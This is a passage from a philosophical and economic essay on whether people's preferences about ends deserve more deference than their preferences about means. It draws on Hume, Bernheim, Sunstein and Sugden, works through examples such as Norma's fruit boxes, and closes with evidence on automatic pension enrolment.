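# Preferences about ends and preferences about means: which should carry more authority?

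## What separates a preference about ends from a preference about means

A preference is a comparative judgment of value. A person who prefers tea to aspirin ranks tea above aspirin by her own standards. A preference about ends concerns what a person ultimately wants, such as freedom from pain, while a preference about means concerns how to get it, such as by drinking tea for a headache. Many philosophers, economists and democratic theorists hold that other people should defer more to a person's preferences about ends than to her preferences about means. They reason that a preference about means rests on beliefs about what leads to what, which can be false, whereas a mistaken end, if there is such a thing, is much harder to identify.

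The idea comes up whenever one party has to decide how far to follow another's wishes, such as when a government designs a pension scheme or a doctor thinks a patient has asked for the wrong treatment. The idea is easy to accept in outline, but its implications are harder to work out, because people rarely say which of their preferences are about ends, and because "defer more" can mean several things.

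A *valuational preference* is a preference about ends, the things one wants for their own sake. An *implementation preference* is a preference for a strategy, policy or object because one expects it to serve an end. Philosophers more often write of intrinsic and instrumental preferences, or of terminal and instrumental values, and the economist Douglas Bernheim draws nearly the same distinction between "direct" and "indirect" judgments. The closest precedent for the term "valuational" is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which distinguishes two kinds of preference change. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may drop the preference once she stops believing this, which is a "doxastic" change because it comes from a change in belief. A person who simply grows tired of a favourite mustard has undergone a "valuational"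 change.

Most preferences over ordinary goods are at least largely preferences about means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

### A test, and where it needs care

In most cases, we can tell a preference about ends from a preference about means by asking whether the person would still want the thing if it led to nothing further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives an example in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate, so she wants to drive to the supermarket, so she wants her car keys in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. She immediately stops wanting the keys, the car and the drive, but she still wants chocolate,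 so she orders a chocolate pizza.

The test works by removing effects. Taken too literally, it gives the wrong answer when an effect is added. Yudkowsky imagines wanting to save a sister's life with penicillin, then supposes that saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The rescuer would put the penicillin away, but this doesn't mean the sister's life mattered only as a means to preserving the Earth. It shows only that the rescuer has other ends too, and that one of them matters more.

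People can also stop the test too early. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think of lower crime as the end until she realizes she wants it for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Her opponent may value freedom for its own sake or for what it brings. Yudkowsky doubts that people can list their values and the links between them, or that they even store the history of how one value came from another. If he is right, a person's report of her own ends is evidence about them but can be wrong.

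An outsider can also sort preferences wrongly, and the stakes are higher. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) discusses a boy who wants to be a paleontologist and grows up to take some other job. Tomasik thinks the man has plausibly not betrayed the boy, because the boy was really predicting what he would enjoy. His underlying preference was to do what made him happy, and that never changed. This may be right about most such boys, but it assumes that the end was enjoyment. A boy who wanted to dig up dinosaurs whether or not he enjoyed it had a valuational preference, and the man he became has dropped it. If outsiders are free to posit a deeper end behind the stated one, they can treat almost any end as a means, and therefore as open to correction.

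### Beliefs and values in one formula

Decision theory gives the distinction an exact form. Let *a* be an action and *o* a possible outcome. The value of the action is

V(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability that the person gives to outcome *o* if she does *a*, U(o) is how much she values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Her ends are in U. Her beliefs about how the world works are in P. Her ranking of actions by V is her set of implementation preferences, and it depends on both.

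Suppose a woman with a headache assigns a value of 10 to relief and 0 to continued pain. She thinks tea works with probability 0.8 and aspirin with probability 0.5, so she prefers tea, which has a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, to aspirin, which has a value of 5. If the true probabilities are 0.2 for tea and 0.7 for aspirin, using them in the formula gives tea a value of 2 and aspirin a value of 7. Her implementation preference reverses, even though what she wants has not changed.

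With only two outcomes, any positive number for relief would give the same reversal as 10, so a friend could correct her choice while knowing almost nothing about her values except that she would rather lose the headache than keep it. Ends and means are easiest to separate in a case like this. If tea and aspirin also differ in a second respect that she cares about, the friend has to know how she weighs it against relief.

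U and V are easy to confuse because both are numbers. Yudkowsky compares them to wind speed and temperature, which can both be written as numbers but are different sorts of thing. Utility is assigned to outcomes, while expected utility is assigned to actions. On this view, an implementation preference is a kind of stored calculation, useful because getting into the car usually leads to the shop. When that link fails, the stored result carries no authority of its own, which is why someone who wants to get into her car to go shopping wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel.

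Behaviour tends to mix what the formula separates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring about the desired thing, so the definition already includes belief. Someone who sees the woman put the kettle on cannot tell whether she wants relief and believes tea will bring it, or has given up on relief and just likes tea.

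In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changing prices and incomes, could account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, all of which look like changes of taste. If they were right, many apparent changes of end would be changes in circumstances or information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey is skeptical of this argument, and Richard Jeffrey's model from the same year helps explain why. In the model, a person who comes to accept a proposition A now values any X as she previously valued X together with A. Her ranking of complete possible worlds stays fixed, so the model describes what happens when only beliefs change, but it doesn't show how often that is the case.

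### Hume's two ways for a passion to be unreasonable

The view that ends and means are not equally open to error goes back at least to *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume's "passions" include desires along with emotions such as fear and grief. He argues that an idea conflicts with reason when it misrepresents its object, but a passion does not represent anything. Being angry, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, is a state that can be neither true nor false. So a passion can be unreasonable only through a judgment that comes with it.

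Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases. It may rest on the supposition that something exists which does not, as when a person hopes for a letter that nobody wrote. Or a person acting on a passion may choose insufficient means because she is mistaken about causes and effects. Even then, Hume adds, the judgment is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. Willing an action as a means is "only secondary", and when the person discovers that the action will not have the effect, she becomes indifferent to it. The woman with the headache is an example. Hume accepts that, on this view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger.

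The asymmetry comes from Hume's distinction between attitudes that depend on a judgment and attitudes that do not, which does not line up perfectly with the distinction between means and ends. Implementation preferences always depend on a judgment, but some valuational preferences do too, though less often. Hume's example of a desire giving way to fact is a longing for some fruit that one believes to be delicious. The longing stops once the person is convinced that the fruit is not delicious. One can say that she wanted the fruit as a means to a pleasant taste, but it seems at least as natural to say that she wanted to eat that delicious thing and was wrong about what it was. Similarly, someone may long for a reunion with a friend for its own sake, not knowing that the friend has died.

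A preference about means can outlast the belief behind it, although Hume also thought that passions yield to a discovered mistake "without any opposition". A man may concede that his vitamin pills do nothing and still take them, either because he has not connected that belief with his habit or because the pills have become a ritual he would miss. If he stops when someone points out the discrepancy, he had an implementation preference that had outlasted its belief. If he knowingly continues, taking the pills has become an end in itself.

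Followers of Hume conclude that reason can criticise preferences only when they derive from other preferences by way of beliefs, or when they are inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, inferred that criticising a means seems to be criticising the belief behind it, so on Hume's view perhaps nobody ever criticises a preference as such. Other philosophers reject this whole picture and treat some preferences as a kind of belief. Hume's claim is only about what reason can condemn, so it takes a further premise to get from "nobody can show that this end is false" to "others should follow it".

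### Preferences that are partly both

Many things are wanted both for themselves and for their effects. Suppose the woman with the headache also enjoys tea, and a cup is worth 6 to her whether or not it helps. On the true probabilities, tea now scores 6 + 2 = 8 and aspirin still scores 7, so tea wins even when she has all the facts. If the cup were worth only 4 to her, tea would score 6 and aspirin would win. The sorting test should therefore measure how much of the desire would remain without the effects, rather than give a yes or no. A pharmacist who knows the exact success rates but not how much she enjoys tea can still recommend the wrong thing.

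Parts of an end differ from means to it. A chess player wants to play well because she wants a good game. Playing well is part of what the good game consists of, not a cause of it in the way that aspirin causes relief. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes an object that is itself of ultimate concern from one that contributes value to something larger. When sorting preferences, a part belongs with the end, since there is no causal link for the player to be mistaken about. She can still be mistaken about what a good game is. She may think it is one she wins quickly, and find after a few quick wins that she wanted a close contest.

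The common label "intrinsic" can be confusing here because everyday philosophical usage applies it both to what is valuable in itself and to what is valuable for its own sake, as though these had to coincide. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) argues for separating the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic from the contrast between ends and means. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, takes up the same point, using "final" for the value something has as an end and "intrinsic" for the value it has through its internal properties. For example, a woman may value her grandmother's ring for its history, so that an exact duplicate would not do, yet not keep it in order to get anything else. Her preference is valuational, and the ring is not a means just because it owes its value to a connection with someone.

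Preferences about process are the most awkward case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Her choice still makes sense, because she cares about not taking the last apple as well as about having one, and the description "Erna has an apple" leaves that out. Similarly, a patient may refuse a treatment on principle, whatever its effects.

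Another guest in the same discussion breaks the same rule for a different reason. He would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He has presumably learned something from the offer about the friend, or about how the evening might go. If so, his beliefs have changed but his ends have not. Erna's manners, by contrast, reflect what she values. The pattern of choices is equally irregular in both cases, so one has to know the reasons to tell whether ends or beliefs explain it.

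If process can be part of an end, so that "relief by way of tea" counts as an outcome, any implementation preference can be redescribed as valuational and the distinction is empty. The sorting test offers some protection because it depends on how the person responds to new information, not on how the outcome is worded. The woman who drank tea only because she trusted it will switch when she learns the true figures, whereas Erna still will not take the last apple after learning more about apples.

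### Three meanings of "more authority"

The *authority* of a preference is its claim to be followed by others. People who say that preferences about ends have more authority than preferences about means may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

"More authority" may mean more weight when someone works out what would be best for a person or a population. The thesis is then that valuational preferences count in full, while implementation preferences count for less, or count only as far as they serve the ends behind them. Many theories of welfare already do something like this by counting *idealised* preferences, those a person would have with full information and clear reasoning. The woman's idealised preference is for aspirin, unless she is fond enough of tea. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there seems to be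 no easy way to work out what anyone's idealised preferences would be.

Authority may also mean resistance to being overridden, so that a preference has more authority when it takes more to justify acting against it. On this version of the thesis, proof that a person is wrong about the facts can be enough to override her preference about a means. Overriding her preference about an end requires a much stronger reason, such as serious harm to other people, and on the strictest view her own good is never a sufficient reason.

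The remaining sense of authority is the right to decide, which means having the last word whether or not one is likely to be correct. In this sense, the thesis is that people should have the last word on their own ends, while others may sometimes choose the means for them.

How much weight a preference deserves is a separate question from who has the right to decide. A small child's wish to be out of pain should weigh heavily with her parents, but she still does not get to choose the treatment. A friend who knows the true success rates may give the woman's preference for tea hardly any weight in judging what would be good for her, but still has no right to slip an aspirin into her cup. Tomasik imagines being able to see that a person's neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, although she herself refuses. Adding up the neurons' preferences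 favours the kick, but Tomasik's intuition is against it because it violates her liberty. The essay gives two further reasons for caution. Outsiders may read a person's interests less accurately than she does, and even if they read them better, that sort of control breeds resentment and gives authoritarian leaders an opening. Both reasons apply to choices of means as much as to choices of ends, so a person can keep the right to choose her own headache remedy even when she is plainly wrong about what works.

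## A shopper and two boxes: why a choice of means can be overruled

Norma has to choose between two closed boxes. The red box holds apples and the yellow box holds pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, so she takes the yellow box. She also likes apples more than pears, so if she looked inside again she would take the red one.

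The example comes from a 2016 article by Bernheim about how far economists can keep assuming that each person is the best judge of her own well-being. Standard welfare economics makes this assumption, so it uses a person's choices to work out what is good for her. If a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich, the economist asks which of the two she would choose, and needs no theory of the good life to say whether she is better off. Behavioural economics, which studies how real decisions depart from the standard model of rational choice, seems to undermine this approach by showing that people often choose badly.

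Bernheim thinks it undermines only part of the assumption. Suppose for now that Norma ultimately wants a particular kind of fruit. Her ranking of fruits is then a direct judgment, and her choice between boxes is an indirect one, since she doesn't care about boxes. Her choice of box was poor, but her ranking of fruits was fine, and we can call the choice a mistake only because we accept the ranking. So Bernheim keeps the assumption for direct judgments and for correctly informed indirect ones, and drops it for the rest. Someone choosing for Norma should ignore her choice of the yellow box and pick the red one.

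### Why her ranking of fruits deserves deference

Bernheim gives two reasons to defer to people's judgments about their own lives. The first is that it is Norma's life. The second is that she knows how she feels, while other people can only make educated guesses.

The argument that it's Norma's life is about her right to decide. As the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, it expresses respect for people as choosers even when they err. But it applies to means as well as ends. If Norma has the final say on fruit because it's her life, she also has the final say on boxes for the same reason.

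Ends and means do differ in how much first-hand knowledge the chooser has. Norma knows what apples taste like to her, but anyone who has looked inside a closed box knows more about its contents than she does. Sunstein compares this argument with John Stuart Mill's claim that ordinary people are far better placed than anyone else to know their own good. That claim is most convincing about a person's tastes and circumstances, and much less convincing about which medicine works or how fast a debt grows, because a stranger may know more about those.

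Other people's reason to give Norma the yellow box also comes only from her liking for the fruit she thinks is in it, and it disappears when the box turns out to hold something else. A friend who hands her the red box is relying on one of Norma's own preferences to correct another, rather than on the friend's taste in fruit. Usually the friend can just tell her what the boxes contain, and nobody has to overrule her choice. The cases are harder when telling her is impossible or doesn't work, or when someone has to choose for her anyway.

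### Counting the same want twice

Philosophers face a similar question in deciding which wants count towards a person's welfare. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reports that everyone in the debate seems to agree that such theories must count only basic desires, which correspond to valuational preferences. His example is someone who wants to turn on a CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, a rock band. Turning on the player does not make him better off unless he hears the music.

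In the simplest version of the theory, the welfare in a life is

W = (total intensity of satisfied basic desires) − (total intensity of frustrated basic desires)

Adding instrumental desires to this sum gives the wrong totals. Suppose the man wants to hear the album with intensity 5, and therefore wants to turn on the player with intensity 5. If both desires count, he gains 10 when the music starts. His friend wants to hear the album just as much, but walks in when it is already playing, so she gains only 5 from the same songs. If the man had also needed to find a plug and borrow the disc, he would have gained 20. And if the player comes on but the speakers are broken, his score is 5 − 5 = 0, because turning on the player offsets not hearing the music. If we count only the desire for music, each listener gains 5 when it plays, and the man scores −5 when it doesn't.

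Even if a theory defers completely to people's ends, it can still imply that many of their choices are mistakes. Heathwood imagines a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, because he wants it for its own sake. But the resulting illness frustrates so many of his other desires that he would have been better off thirsty. This conclusion comes from adding up what he actually wants, without considering what he would want if he were better informed.

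The agreement on basic desires has weakened since then. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes a father who very much wants his son to get A's on his report card, and sees him get them. This seems good for the father, even if he wants the grades only for the sake of something else that he couldn't name without some thought. Heathwood also describes a smoker who is trying to quit. What he wants most is not to smoke, and he succeeds every day for a month, but the month is miserable. Counting only basic desires would explain the smoker's case, since he abstains for the sake of his health, but not the father's. Heathwood now prefers to ask whether the person finds the thing genuinely appealing or is merely disposed to pursue it. The father finds the A's appealing, while the smoker finds nothing appealing about going without cigarettes. *Desire and motivation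 in desire theories of well-being* leaves open whether to exclude instrumental desires, partly because they are hard to tell apart from intrinsic ones and partly because they may not exist.

If the father learned that the school had mixed up the report cards, he would probably stop thinking that anything good had happened. That suggests the A's mattered to him mostly as a sign of how his son was doing, and that adding the grades to the son's progress would count one good thing twice. If he would still treasure the sight of the A's, he wanted them partly for themselves. I think the double-counting argument still holds in this example, but it is about how much weight to give a preference, and it doesn't permit anyone to take the CD player's remote control out of someone else's hand.

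### Finding a mistake without assuming "true preferences"

Before anyone can correct Norma's choice, they have to know that it was a mistake. Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular. Economists infer preferences from choices, so they would already need to know the preferences to tell which choices to trust.

Bernheim avoids the circle by looking at what the person understood. A mistaken choice meets two conditions. The first is *characterisation failure*, which means that the person's picture of her options, or of what they lead to, conflicts with information available to her. The second is that she would have picked another available option over the one she took in a setting where she did not misunderstand. Both are necessary, because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma had liked pears more than apples, she would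 still have been wrong about the yellow box, but right to take it.

American visitors to London sometimes look only left before stepping into the road, although traffic comes from the right. Most of us would pull such a visitor back without hesitating, but Bernheim wants a better justification than that the action looks stupid. If the visitor says "I thought it was safe to cross" and waits for traffic when he does look both ways, we have evidence of both features.

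An economist can ask Norma beforehand what she thinks the boxes contain. What she says afterwards can help too, but regret alone doesn't show that she was mistaken about the contents. If she opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may simply have changed her mind, and there is no reason to favour her later judgment over her earlier one. If she says she forgot about the pears and thought there were bananas, she has identified the mistaken belief behind her choice.

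The method can work even when nobody knows the true odds. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passed. When asked, she says she passed 70 percent of her earlier science tests, but she actually passed 90 percent. Once reminded of this, she will pay up to $80. If further questions reveal no other errors, the economist should use the $80 valuation and discard the $60 one. If she had turned down the security at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10 by her own standards.

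Bernheim holds other economists to the same standard. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that people buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and they treated the purchases made without tax on the tags as mistakes. But their survey of shoppers leaving the store showed that people knew about the tax. The new tags may have corrected an error, or they may have made shoppers care more about a tax they already knew about by drawing attention to it. Bernheim concludes that the three economists assumed characterisation failure without proving it.

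According to Bernheim, existing economic research has never shown that people like some things "too much" and others "not enough". Cases that seem to show this usually turn out to involve indirect judgments. In the rest, the economist and the consumer disagree about what makes a life good, and there is no objective ground for preferring the economist's opinion.

This is weaker evidence that ends are reliable than it first appears. On Bernheim's definition, a mistake requires a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. If Norma knows exactly what eating an apple is like and what will follow from it, she has nothing left to misunderstand. An experiment of this kind therefore could not detect a mistaken end, such as liking apples too much, even if she had one.

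### Even apples are wanted for something

Sunstein objects that almost every choice a regulator deals with is indirect. People may want friendship for its own sake, but they hardly want apples that way. Norma probably prefers apples because she thinks they taste better or are healthier, and she could be wrong about either. The same goes for someone choosing between two versions of a car, who is judging their looks, reliability, storage space, price and how often they need refuelling.

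The objection becomes more serious when we ask where the chain of means and ends stops. Norma wants the box for the fruit, but perhaps she wants the fruit as a good snack, the snack for a good afternoon, and the afternoon as a contribution to a good life. If only the wish for a good life counts as a direct judgment, then a rule of deferring to direct judgments hardly limits regulators, because everything they might want to change is a means. If some nearer ends also count, it is unclear which ones. Sunstein asks whether a preference for an exciting, risky life over a long, safe one is direct or indirect, and thinks such questions are not easy to answer.

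Bernheim anticipated part of this. He allows that Norma's ultimate goal may be a mental state such as satisfaction, in which case every choice of food is indirect. But she has eaten plenty of apples, pears and bananas, and as long as she knows what eating each is like, her choice between *open* boxes is correctly informed and deserves the same deference as a direct judgment. He also considers the objection that nearly all observed judgments are indirect and that faulty reasoning affects all of them, which would leave economists with nothing to defer to. He replies that few behavioural economists believe faulty reasoning is that widespread, since their research has generally found problems in limited areas.

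The reply works for fruit, but less well for a first mortgage or a move to another country, where people have little experience to draw on. Sunstein distinguishes between knowing whether you like something while you are having it and predicting whether you will like it, and people can be good at the first and bad at the second. Norma's private access to her own feelings gives her an advantage only in judging feelings she has already had.

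Tomasik thinks the boy who wants to be a paleontologist is really forecasting what he will enjoy. If so, becoming a paleontologist is a means to enjoyment, and the boy can be wrong about it just as Norma was wrong about the yellow box. This reading also raises a problem of double counting. If the boy and the man he becomes share a single preference, to do what makes him happy, it is unclear whether that counts once or twice. Tomasik counts the moments at which someone holds the preference, so a preference held for decades counts for more than one held for a day.

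Tomasik also has some sympathy for the opposite reading, that the man overrides the boy much as a new ruling coalition overrides the old one. We could try to tell which reading is right by using Bernheim's factual questions. We could ask the boy what he thinks paleontologists do all day, and tell him about the months of cleaning small fragments and applying for grants. If he loses interest, he was mostly forecasting enjoyment. If he says he wants to find out about dinosaurs even if the work is dull, his wish is more than a forecast. A seven-year-old's answer would not settle the matter, but it would be better evidence than an adult's assumption that all boys want to be happy.

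### Ends that make a life go worse

Sunstein's other objection is that people's ends, even when they really are ends, can make their lives go worse. Someone may die early or fall seriously ill for the sake of something that was not nearly worth it on any plausible account of welfare. Bernheim would call this a difference of opinion. Sunstein thinks that phrase is too weak when every reasonable view of a good life supports the same conclusion, and that an analyst may have data or a worked-out account of welfare, not just an opinion.

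Sunstein still urges caution, and the cases he uses against a purely hedonistic view of welfare show why. Mary, a professional tennis player, doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get. John works long hours in public service and doesn't especially enjoy them, but he doesn't want to do anything else. An outsider who assumed that everyone's real end is enjoyment would misunderstand what Mary and John want, and so conclude that they had chosen poor means.

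So Sunstein proposes that outsiders should presume each person to be the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. They can set this presumption aside when a choice leads to a life that is bad on any reasonable account. The presumption doesn't distinguish between ends and means, but Sunstein expects that in practice it will mostly support means paternalism, which helps people reach the ends they already have.

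The two approaches differ most clearly over the words "free of behavioural biases". Sunstein imagines Susan, who turns down a hybrid car that would have saved her a lot of money on fuel. She suffers from present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate future, and Sunstein says she was not the best judge of her own well-being. Bernheim would first ask whether she had misunderstood anything. If she thought the savings were tiny, she had misunderstood the figures. If she knew the figures and cared more about money now, calling her biased already assumes that the patient point of view is right, and he argues that one could equally say people go wrong by over-intellectualising about the future. I think Bernheim is right to want an argument here, because "bias" can name a demonstrated error but can also be used to disapprove of someone's ends without admitting it.

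### Sugden's criticism

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that even Bernheim's modest corrections assume too much. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) had criticised behavioural economists for picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would be revealed if the errors were removed. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent reasons. He suggests that context-dependence "goes all the way down", so that momentary cues may affect people's sense of what matters in life as much as they affect which snack they pick.

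Bernheim accepts much of this. He regards "true preferences" as a fiction, and thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights can change with the setting, so even direct judgments can conflict. His framework discards the choices that rest on a misunderstanding and leaves the remaining conflicts unresolved. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's well-informed valuations of an object range from $3 to $5, the economist concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Sugden agrees that this part of the method involves no inner rational agent, but he objects to the earlier step, in which the economist decides which choices to discard.

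He concedes that this step may be "unexceptionable" in the case of Norma's boxes. His main target is an experiment on compound interest by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. Bernheim explains its design with two investments. One invests $10 at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days. The other promises $24 in 15 days. They are equivalent, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. But a man who ignores compounding will expect the first to pay only 10 + 15 × 0.60 = $19. Suppose he would pay up to $18 for a promise of $24 and up to $14.25 for a promise of $19. If the first investment costs $16, he will turn it down and lose $2 of value by his own standards.

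A gap between the two valuations doesn't prove that either is a mistake, because the two descriptions might make him think about the future differently. So the researchers also tested whether people understood compound interest. When someone failed the test, the researchers treated the valuation of the plainly described investment as correct. They used this method to evaluate a financial education course, and Bernheim describes the results as discouraging. The course improved people's knowledge and pushed their valuations in the expected direction, but it did not raise overall welfare. People's behaviour responded only to the course's motivational rhetoric, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately.

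Sugden replies that a final payout and a rate of return are like two languages for describing the same investment, neither more correct than the other. Bernheim argues in defence that the person cares only about how much money changes hands now and later, but Sugden answers that one could just as well say she cares only about the rate of return. More importantly, he doubts that an ordinary person untrained in finance first works out the payout and then decides what it is worth to her. If she doesn't, there may be no belief about the payout for the economist to correct. Sugden calls it "rationalistic elitism" to infer that her everyday decisions are mistaken because she doesn't know some mathematics.

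The comparison with languages doesn't seem right to me. People spend dollars, and a rate of return matters to most of them because of the dollars it produces. Someone who expects $19 and receives $24 has been wrong about something she cares about. But Sugden is right that failing a test is indirect evidence. It shows that she couldn't have calculated the payout properly, but not whether her valuation came from a bad calculation, a rough feeling about 6 percent, or something else. The researcher could ask her what she expects to receive, or see what information she would pay for. If she would pay to learn the final payout when she knows only the rate, but wouldn't pay to learn the rate when she knows the payout, then she wants to know about the payout rather than the rate.

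Sugden's broader point about context also applies to Norma. Suppose she prefers apples to pears at noon and pears to apples in the evening, with full knowledge of both. She is still wrong about what the yellow box contains, but nobody can say that the red box would be better for her in general. We can correct a choice of means only if the end stays stable for long enough. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics (2021)*, by Johanna Thoma, defends Bernheim's framework by rethinking its normative basis. On Sugden's account of the proposal, the preferences that matter are those a person would reach by reasoning well from her current subjective interests. He answers that those interests may be just as responsive to passing cues. That may be true in some cases, but most people's preference for not being hit by a London bus does not depend on the time of day.

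Sugden would rather assess economic institutions by the opportunities they give people than by people's welfare. For example, a 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether she will want to spend it on a cruise or on helping stray dogs. This approach avoids judging anyone's ends, but a friend can't use it to decide which box to pick up when Norma is ill and has asked for some fruit.

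### If pure ends are rare

If hardly any preference is purely about ends, the thesis can still hold as a comparison between one preference and another that depends on it, but not as a list of protected ends with everything else open to correction. Norma's liking for apples may be a means to a pleasant afternoon, but it is an end relative to the boxes, and that is enough to show she took the wrong box.

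Correction also gets harder further along the chain. To correct Norma's choice of box, a friend has to lift a lid and know that she likes apples more than pears. To correct her choice of apples, the friend has to know why she eats them. If she eats them for her health, a nutritionist might have something to tell her, but if she eats them for the taste, she knows best. To show that pleasant snacks are a poor means to a good life, someone would need to know what she counts as a good life and how she weighs its parts. This limits how much a regulator can do with Sunstein's observation that everything is a means to a good life. "A good life" is too vague a standard for correcting choices until somebody specifies what it includes, and specifying that means choosing ends.

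The thesis therefore holds, but as a matter of degree, and it gives less practical guidance than the original example suggests. A choice of means that someone has made many times, with quick and clear results, deserves nearly as much deference as an end, while a supposed end that is really a forecast about an unfamiliar life deserves less than it seems to. The comparison also doesn't answer Sunstein's worry about ends that ruin a life, because it only helps us decide which of a person's preferences to use in correcting the others. If Norma opens both boxes, knows what she is getting, and still takes the pears, her friend can disagree with her taste but can no longer claim that overruling her would help her get what she wants.

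## Workers who save little: correcting the means or imposing an end?

Norma's friend could settle the question of the boxes by lifting a lid. An employer with a pension scheme can see from the payroll that some staff save little or nothing, but not why. Some may want a comfortable old age and keep putting off the paperwork, while others would rather have the money now.

The usual response is automatic enrolment, in which the employer signs new staff up at a set contribution rate and lets them opt out. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) lists six countries that have adopted it nationally, including Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. American law now requires it for most new 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement savings plans. Supporters defend it as means paternalism, because they think workers already want enough to live on in old age and the default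 helps them get it. But if some workers don't want that, or want it much less than the employer supposes, the same default is ends paternalism, because it replaces their aims with someone else's.

### What the default does to saving

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), one of the pioneering studies, used records from a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its savings scheme on 1 April 1998. Before that date, employees who wanted to contribute had to fill in a form or phone the record keeper, then pick a contribution rate and a fund. After it, the company enrolled all new hires at 3 percent of pay, in a money market fund, unless they declined. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the firm for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group 37 percent were contributing,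 compared with 86 percent in the later group.

The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining, but this seems to explain very little of the gap. Among employees who had been there for 15 to 27 months and had to sign themselves up, participation was 48.7 percent for those who had waited the full year and 49.4 percent for those who could join sooner because of the change.

Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76 percent stayed at the company's default contribution of 3 percent of pay, a rate that only about 10 percent of other participants had chosen. The average rate among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent. If we count non-participants as saving nothing, the average across all new hires still rose from about 2.7 to about 3.8 percent of pay, though much less sharply than participation did.

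Some people probably saved less because of the default. If it had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53 percent of the new hires would have been at the 3 percent rate, but 65 percent were. Madrian and Shea infer that the other 12 percent of new hires would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. They attribute this partly to inertia, and think many employees took the default as advice from the company. If a worker would have chosen 6 percent but stays at 3 percent because it is the default, the default has not corrected her means.

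Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, explain that take-home pay never falls, so workers don't feel the contribution as a loss. Participants stay in until they reach a preset limit or opt out, so inertia now keeps them saving. At the first company to try it, 78 percent of those offered the plan joined. According to *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), the participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay over 40 months. Because they had chosen to join, some of them might have raised their saving anyway. But the scheme has a better claim than automatic enrolment to serve workers' own ends, since each participant had to agree to it.

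Getting more people into a retirement scheme may add little to the money they have at retirement. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. Most earlier research had looked at people who stayed with the firm, but this study estimated the effect over a career of changing jobs, assuming that each person would behave the same way at the next employer. Automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, automatic increases added to an existing scheme raised it by 0.2 percent, and both introduced together raised it by 0.8 percent. The average across all nine firms was 0.6 percent, compared with the 2.6 percent projected from the first year's contributions.

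The difference has several causes. Employees who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Many workers refused the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase and only 29 percent accepted the third. Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's matching contributions. When people left a job, 42 percent of the money in their accounts was paid out in cash.

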